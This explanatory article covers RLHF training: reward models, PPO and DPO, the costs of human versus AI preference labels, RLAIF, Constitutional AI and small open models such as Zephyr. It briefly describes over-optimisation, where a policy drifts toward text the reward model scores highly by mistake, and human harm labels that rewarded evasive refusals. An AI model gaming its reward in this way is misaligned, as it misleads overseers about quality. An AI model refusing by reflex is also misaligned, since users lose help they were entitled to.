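# Replacing human preference labels in RLHF, and how well small models generalise without them

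## How preference labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get many of them from other models, or replace them with automatic checks, lists of criteria or a stronger model's answers. It is unclear whether small models trained on these substitutes still do well on tasks unlike their training data, and understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of the training procedure.

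A language model trained on preference labels first goes through pretraining, which adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), two models were given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference training among other stages, named George W. Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

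### From demonstrations to labels

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers for the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model was trained on about 13,000 prompts with these answers and learned to reproduce the answers word by word.

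SFT is limited because somebody has to write the ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, that no single correct answer exists for tone, safety or creativity, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write a good one.

The second step collects comparisons. A language model picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. A labeller reads both and marks the better one, and this record is called a preference label. Labellers often use a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that even early projects with eight-point scales reduced the result to a binary choice before training. He also warns that "chosen" means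 only that the labeller preferred that answer to the other one shown, and that both may be wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up labelling by asking each labeller to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise labels, and ranking nine gives 36. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### The reward model

A few tens of thousands of labelled prompts cannot cover every answer the model might produce in training. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any answer to any prompt. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number.

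Labels record choices and the reward model outputs scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

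loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer),

averaged over all labelled pairs, with log the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is σ(1.0) = 0.73. If the label records that preference, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the label is flipped, the recorded choice has a predicted probability of only 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The flipped label also produces a larger correction to the scores, because the size of the correction is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This is 0.73 for the flipped label and 0.27 for the correct one.

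However, a flipped label is not always a mistake. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the first answer, a score difference of about 1.0 minimises the total loss. Random disagreement shrinks the differences between scores without changing their order, but a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can change the order. Collecting more labels with the same bias will not correct this.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit just as well. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Their reward models were only moderately accurate, matching 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% of those made by labellers who had not.

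### Optimising the policy

In the third step, the language model, now called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000) but no new labels. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. A newer one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

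The policy does not maximise the score alone. The objective is

maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model (normally the model as SFT left it), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the price of moving. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set it at 0.05. At that price, an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was under the reference model loses 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward.

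The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, most of them from the SFT model or something close to it. Far from that range, its scores are little better than guesses, and a policy trained without the penalty will drift towards text that scores high by mistake. The score then rises while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty reduces both risks but does not eliminate them.

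### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip a good part of this machinery. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

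r = β · log(π / π₀) + β · log Z.

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

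DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to sample answers from the policy during training. It still needs preference labels and relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Much of its appeal to groups with limited compute is that training becomes ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs.

Standard DPO is an offline method because it learns only from the answers in that fixed file, which all existed before training began. PPO and GRPO are online methods because they learn from answers that the current policy has just produced. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) link this difference to behaviour outside the training domain in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. On their account, an offline method keeps strengthening whatever features separate the chosen from the rejected answers in one fixed set, while an online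 method works on answers that change as the policy changes.

Online training uses fresh answers, but the reward model that scores them may have been trained on old labels. Developers can deal with this by working in rounds. After each round of training, they collect labels on the improved model's answers and fit a new reward model for the next round. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Practitioners call data on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained. Lambert notes that they use the term more loosely for preference labels, to cover answers from any recent version of the same model family.

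### Why small models, and which model is small

From here on, "small model" means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, which includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter (7B and 8B) models common in academic experiments. Small models are cheap to run. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, while a 175B model takes up 350 gigabytes and needs several. Running costs matter even to the largest companies. Lambert says OpenAI's GPT-4.5 largely failed as a consumer product because its base model was too large to serve to millions of users.

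The shortage of human labels also affects small models most, because many of them are built by open groups that, in Lambert's account, could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. But some small models come from companies that can afford plenty of labels, such as Meta, which makes Llama-3.1-8B.

"Small" describes the policy, and the other models involved may be much larger. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters but used only 6B reward models, partly to save computing and partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. Their smallest policy therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. A separate language model may also act as a judge, prompted to compare or score answers. Kirk and colleagues trained 7B policies and used GPT-4 to judge them. Users run only the policy, so a small one can take little computing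 to use even if a much larger model was used to train or test it.

### Measuring the result

The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a person or a judge prefers a model's answer to another answer to the same prompt. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs, for instance, may be measured on answers that the policy would rarely give.

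A model's win rate depends on which model it is compared with. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the plain 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the plain 175B GPT-3. This is striking evidence for preference training, but we can infer little from it about what the 1.3B model knows.

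Researchers say that a model "generalises" when they mean quite different things:

- **New prompts of the same kind.** Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. The people were new, but they were using the same product for similar purposes.
- **A new domain.** Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Karouzos and colleagues used the same pair of datasets.
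- **Retained general ability.** Preference training can damage skills that it never touches. InstructGPT at first lost ground to GPT-3 on reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in another, and the first is much the easiest to achieve.

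Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in a new domain.

Model A scores 80% on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles, a gap of 20 points. Model B's gap is 2 points, with 50% on Reddit posts and 48% on news articles.

Model B has a much smaller gap but is the worse choice for both jobs. This happens with real models too. In the domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO on Reddit preferences won 44.30% of comparisons on Reddit and 59.69% on news, a gap of minus 15.39 points. The same model had scored 59.57% on Reddit before PPO, and the researchers attribute the negative gap partly to forgetting, though on its own it looks like excellent transfer. A gap can also exist before preference training. The untuned Llama base model had a gap of 29.01 points, while the base version of Olmo 3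 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a gap of 2.64. A gap is therefore informative only alongside the win rate in the new domain and the base model's original gap.

Neither number measures output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A judge sees one answer at a time from each model, so a model that writes the same good story 16 times can win as often as one that writes 16 different good stories. To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and computed the distances between the vectors. They also compared answers across prompts, since a model can answer every prompt in the same style.

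In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the same three Sheffield researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), show that quality can improve while diversity falls. On creative writing, the fully trained versions of Olmo 3 7B won more than 97% of comparisons with their base model, but the diversity of meaning in their stories fell by about 63%. In one of those versions the variety of wording increased, so a count of distinct phrases would have missed the loss.

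Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. A base model that gets a problem wrong in ten different ways counts as diverse, and training that removes the wrong answers will lower its diversity score. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity again among the correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the drop remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, and most of the rest came from losing wrong programs.

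## What human preference labels cost

Having a person compare two answers costs far more than having a language model do it, which usually costs a cent or two at most. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF (August 2026), Lambert estimates that human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, and feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs under $0.01. At those prices, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons costs $60,000 to $600,000 or more with human labellers and less than $600 with a model.

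Lambert offers these figures as estimates, without a breakdown. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per human label, near the bottom of his range, by dividing the annotation cost of an older dataset by its number of samples. A team would plausibly pay annotators this much for similar data, and the estimate excludes all other costs. For comparison, the paper had an 8B model write answers and a 32B model label them, at a combined cost of $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness data and $0.0194 for summaries. The human labels therefore cost between 67 and 152 times as much.

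Simpler judgements are much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that human labels of whether TikTok comments were hate speech cost $0.083 each, against $0.001 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The human labellers earned £9 an hour, or about $12, so they spent around 25 seconds on each comment if all the money went on wages. At that wage, $1 buys five minutes of work, a more realistic time for reading two long answers and choosing between them.

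### The 2023 calculation and its update

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, set out their arithmetic in full. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the same procedure as RLHF with a model's labels in place of people's, and in their experiments it did about as well. Their cost example was a Reddit post with two candidate summaries. The prompt came to 830 tokens (the words and word fragments by which providers bill) and the judge's explanation to 61. They ran each query twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, so one label cost

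2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057, or about $0.06.

The estimate for human labels uses the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and both summaries averaged 304 words, so the estimated cost per label is 304 × $0.11/50 = $0.67.

This assumes that the labeller only reads the text and makes a choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the people who labelled these Reddit summaries also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, and then rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Lee and colleagues also left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the machine labelling. Their conclusion that AI labels were over ten times cheaper probably understates the difference.

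Machine labelling has since become cheaper. In OpenAI's price list for autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. With the same two queries, a label costs $0.023 with Astra, $0.0045 with Sol and $0.0002 with Luna. Prices are still falling. The previous Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20 from 30 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

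| Task and basis | Human label | Model label | 60,000 human labels | 60,000 model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data, Lambert's estimate, 2026 | $1 to $10+ | under $0.01 | $60,000 to $600,000+ | under $600 |
| Preference data, *Human or Synthetic?*, 2026 | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.010 to $0.019 | $78,000 to $93,000 | $612 to $1,164 |
| Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.057 | about $40,000 | about $3,400 |
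| The same summaries with GPT-6 Sol, 2026 | – | $0.0045 | – | about $270 |
| Hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 | about $5,000 | about $60 |

However, 61 tokens is a very short explanation. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each choice, a label would cost about $0.12 from Astra, twice the 2023 price of a GPT-4 label, but only $0.023 from Sol.

### Contracts and discarded work

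Much of the difficulty of buying human data doesn't show up in the price per label. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The first weeks are mostly calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the deliveries continue anyway, and the team collects comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in.

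Discarding labels raises the effective price of those kept. A buyer who pays $5 per label and keeps 70% of them pays $7.14 per label used. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their label count understated the human cost, because they had also paid for quality-control questions and for poor labellers' work that they discarded.

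Collecting preference labels also takes researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers and wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. They also held office hours, ran a chat room for difficult cases and fired the weakest performers.

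A small group may struggle to get a contract because vendors have a limited supply of labellers and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Buyers also have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, buyers spend millions and waste part of it, and few teams have the staff to use human data fully.

### Why labels go stale

A reward model trained on old preference labels becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change, even though the labels still accurately record what people preferred. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale" and describe regular retraining as time-consuming. Retraining with new human labels is also expensive, since a second set of 60,000 doubles the labelling cost. Relabelling 60,000 short summaries with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $270.

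Slow delivery makes this worse. The last batch of a six-week contract may compare answers from a model version the team has since replaced, and Lambert says that data a team can't feed straight into training often goes stale and is wasted. He notes that written answers for SFT don't have this problem, because developers train a base model on them directly and they don't compare the model's own outputs.

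Labellers' standards could also drift over time. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included some comparisons between their SFT model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Labellers chose the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate.

On-policy labels are more useful for training, but they are also harder to get right, because people must choose between answers that closely resemble each other. When one summary came from the SFT model and the other from a person, the researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time. When both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, agreement fell to about 65%, while chance would give 50%.

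### Disagreement and repeated labelling

On summaries from a 1.3B model, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Recruiting better labellers would therefore not have removed most of the disagreement.

Taking the majority of three people's labels for each comparison raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the price. If each labeller independently had a 72% chance of matching the researcher on every comparison, a majority of three would have matched 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The actual gain was about half as large, presumably because some comparisons are close calls on which a third opinion helps little. Discussion worked much better, raising agreement among the researchers to about 95%, but it costs more than a vote.

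Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. This seems sensible, since they found it was better to include even low-confidence labels than to omit them. Labelling each comparison several times also raises the cost of every round of collection. With three labellers per comparison, two rounds of 60,000 comparisons each would need 360,000 labels, which would cost $360,000 to $3.6 million at Lambert's prices.

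Paying for experts does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight factors, after a 90-minute calibration session. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. Responses about suicide and self-harm produced some of the widest disagreement. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of an AI, and nearly always gave a 2 when a colleague gave a 4.

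Pairwise comparisons would remove some of the difference between these ratings, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists also had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and the third put cultural context first. Three raters are too few to show how common this is, but more labels from each of them would not have resolved the disagreement.

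### What developers buy and what is open

Outsiders do not know how much human preference data the leading developers still buy. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that the large laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The wider data-labelling market is large. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that the labelling company Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. That revenue is not broken down by type of data, so it does not show how much developers spent on preference labels.

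Little of this data becomes public, partly because vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing it. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent open collections are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, from the NVIDIA team that makes the Nemotron models.

Academic studies also use older sets. OpenAI's Reddit data has about 92,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets have over 40,000 training examples each. Another set, Stanford Human Preferences, is built from existing Reddit data. After correcting for answer length, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement over SFT from training on it, with either human or AI labels. All these sets are free to download, but their answers come from people or other models, so they are off-policy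 for a new policy from the start.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling companies' revenues in 2024 were about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. However, their compute figure covers only the final training runs, not earlier research or the cost of building data centres.

Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per item in their two worked cases. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of compute. The samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of compute, so its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the cost of the compute. They point out that the ratios would still be about 3 and 17 at $10 per item.

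At $1 per item, the ratio of data cost to compute cost falls to 0.28 for MiniMax and 1.7 for SkyRL-SQL. Data would cost more than compute only above $3.57 per item for MiniMax and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. A price of $100 may be fair for a difficult problem with a checked, expert-written answer, which is the kind of data Zhu and Kang have in mind, but it is at least ten times the usual price of a preference label. MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, so the $14 million is an estimate of what human labelling would have cost at $100 per item.

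The claim is more convincing for small models, which can be very cheap to train. If a run costs a few hundred dollars, as SkyRL-SQL's did, 60,000 human preference labels would cost far more than the compute, even at $1 each.

### What stays human

When labelling is automated, people still write many of the prompts, which determine what the model practises on. Lambert names writing prompts as a main use of human data today, along with difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. People also write the labelling guidelines. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling, the AI judges received nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples.

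People also have to check the AI judge. Lee and colleagues compared their AI labels with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. To test the finished policies, they had three people assess each of about 2,000 items. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which describes a way to extend a small number of labels to many pairs, used an AI judge for most of its testing because a full human evaluation would have taken about 20,000 judgements. People checked six pairings of models, with 250 comparisons each, and favoured the same model as the AI judge in all six. At Lambert's prices, those 1,500 comparisons would cost $1,500 to $15,000, several times the cost of using GPT-6 Sol to label 60,000 pairs of short summaries for training.

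## Preference labels written by another model

Lee and colleagues credit the first work on RLAIF to Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles in plain English, which they call a constitution, and had a model apply them. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Their main models were large, with 52 billion parameters.

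The method has two stages, and the first involves no preference labels. Bai and colleagues started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these and a model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then ask the model to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

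The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers as options A and B, and its probabilities for A and B became the preference label. This gave 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model. People still supplied about 43% of the labels.

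Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the test favoured the AI labels. The human harm labels came from an earlier project whose workers had simply picked the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any objection, so the assistant trained on the old labels had learned to give replies that the new test marked down. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. It does show a practical advantage of written principles, since a developer who changes the goal can edit a sentence and relabel the data cheaply.

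### From two answers to a soft label

Lee and colleagues' version of RLAIF replaces the constitution with something closer to the instructions that human labellers get. The judge's prompt opens with a description of the task. For summaries, the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Solved examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text and its two candidate summaries, and ends with an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=".

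If the researchers want the judge to reason first, they query it twice. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better. They paste the explanation into a second prompt, add the unfinished line and read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token.

Take an invented pair, summaries A and B, with A shown first. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, and the other 0.10 goes to irrelevant tokens. Dividing by the total of 0.90 leaves 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The researchers then reverse the order, so that A is now number 2. This time the judge gives 0.36 to "1" and 0.54 to "2", which makes 0.60 for A. The final label is the average:

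P(A preferred) = (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70.

This is a soft label, because it records a probability where a human label usually records only a winner. The reward model learns from it through a slightly longer version of the usual loss. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

loss = −0.70 · log σ(d) − 0.30 · log(1 − σ(d)).

If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, then d is 0.4, σ(d) is 0.60 and the loss is 0.63. Training widens the difference until σ(d) reaches 0.70, at d = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, where the loss is at its minimum of 0.61. With a hard label for A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. One soft label can therefore provide information that would otherwise take many human votes, as long as the judge's probabilities roughly match the share of people who would agree.

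Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, but soft labels are harder to obtain when the labelling model reasons before it answers. The written reasoning usually includes a choice of the better response, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped every probability to between 0.40 and 0.60. A probability of 0.99 then becomes 0.60, and the target score difference for the reward model drops from 4.6 to 0.41. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

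The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF, except that Lee and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO.

The prompt also affected how often the judge agreed with human labels. For summaries, detailed instructions and a request for reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. The best prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness gained 1.3 and 2.7 points over the basic ones. Solved examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement, to as little as 72.8%. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five, so prompting techniques evidently don't carry over well from one judge to another.

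### AI labels for small open models

Constitutional AI was a company's method for its own large models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gave open developers a comparable resource. The team collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from 7B open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score.

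Cui and colleagues showed the labelling model all four answers to a prompt at once to keep its standard consistent. Four answers make six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 in total. The published count is 340,025, presumably because some answers tied.

GPT-4's labels agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with one another. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random choice would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

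Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained without human preference labels, was trained on an earlier version of this dataset. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. The DPO step took two to four hours on 16 graphics cards. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three.

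If the four scores are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, this rule pairs the best answer with the near-equal one a third of the time. Standard DPO ignores the size of the gap, so it treats that pair the same way as 4.5 against 1.5. Tunstall and colleagues preferred the rule to always rejecting the worst answer because it made the data more varied and the task harder.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times the size and which Meta trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, a test of single answers, Zephyr's win rate was slightly lower, at 90.6% against 92.7%.

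These results don't show how much the AI labels contributed to Zephyr's performance. Mistral's own chat version of the same 7B base model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, so a good base model had already closed the gap with Llama. Zephyr's developers also did not train a version on human labels for comparison. GPT-4 supplied the training labels and graded both tests, which could favour Zephyr if it had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in maths and coding, and its developers did not address safety.

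### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 with Google's PaLM 2 models. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version they used, and the judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest. They give no parameter counts, so it is unclear whether the policy counts as small here. For each task they trained one policy on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, and people compared the two policies' outputs.

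Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained with AI labels and 161 from the one trained with human labels, compared with 132 from the SFT model. People tend to favour longer summaries, so Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating the length ratio to the chance of winning, and used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length.

| Result in human evaluation | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
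|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: AI labels | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers: human labels | 76% | 78% |
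| Harmless answers: SFT | 64% | 64% |

On summaries, the correction removes more than half of the advantage over SFT, but it does so equally for both kinds of label. The two-point differences between them are too small to mean much. In a separate evaluation, a policy trained with the same labelling prompt beat SFT 67% of the time, compared with 71% in the main experiment. On harmlessness, however, the 12-point advantage for AI labels was statistically significant.

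When the researchers compared the summaries side by side, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never mentioned, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind check of 70 examples, they found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Training on both sets of labels together did no better than training on human labels alone.

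The comparison covers short summaries and dialogues written by models from one family, and the human labels came from existing public datasets. Better human labels might have outperformed the model's labels. Still, for ordinary judgements of quality, these results give little reason to pay more than ten times as much for each human label.

### Why a less accurate reward model did no harm

The equal win rates are puzzling because the AI labels produced less accurate reward models. On held-out human labels for summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels picked the summary humans preferred 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. For harmlessness, they were 69.7% and 72.1%, yet the less accurate reward model produced the clearly better policy.

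This is partly because the accuracy test favours human labels. The held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those particular labellers' habits. Lee and colleagues point this out, and results from UltraFeedback suggest that the effect is large. Cui and colleagues trained one 13B reward model on their AI labels alone and another on those labels plus three public preference datasets. The second model was between 4.3 and 7.2 points more accurate on held-out pairs from those three datasets, but only 0.1 points more accurate on a fourth dataset that neither model had trained on.

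Beyond a certain point, a more accurate reward model also seems to do little for the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on the same 8B policy with 17 reward models, and scored the reward models on their new benchmark. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, measured by the average over nine standard tests.

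The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these barely improved the policy despite top benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues built all their reward models from PaLM 2 XS, the same model as the policy, and trained them on the same pairs. Both reward models may well have been good enough that the difference between them didn't matter, though their accuracies cannot be placed on Malik and colleagues' scale.

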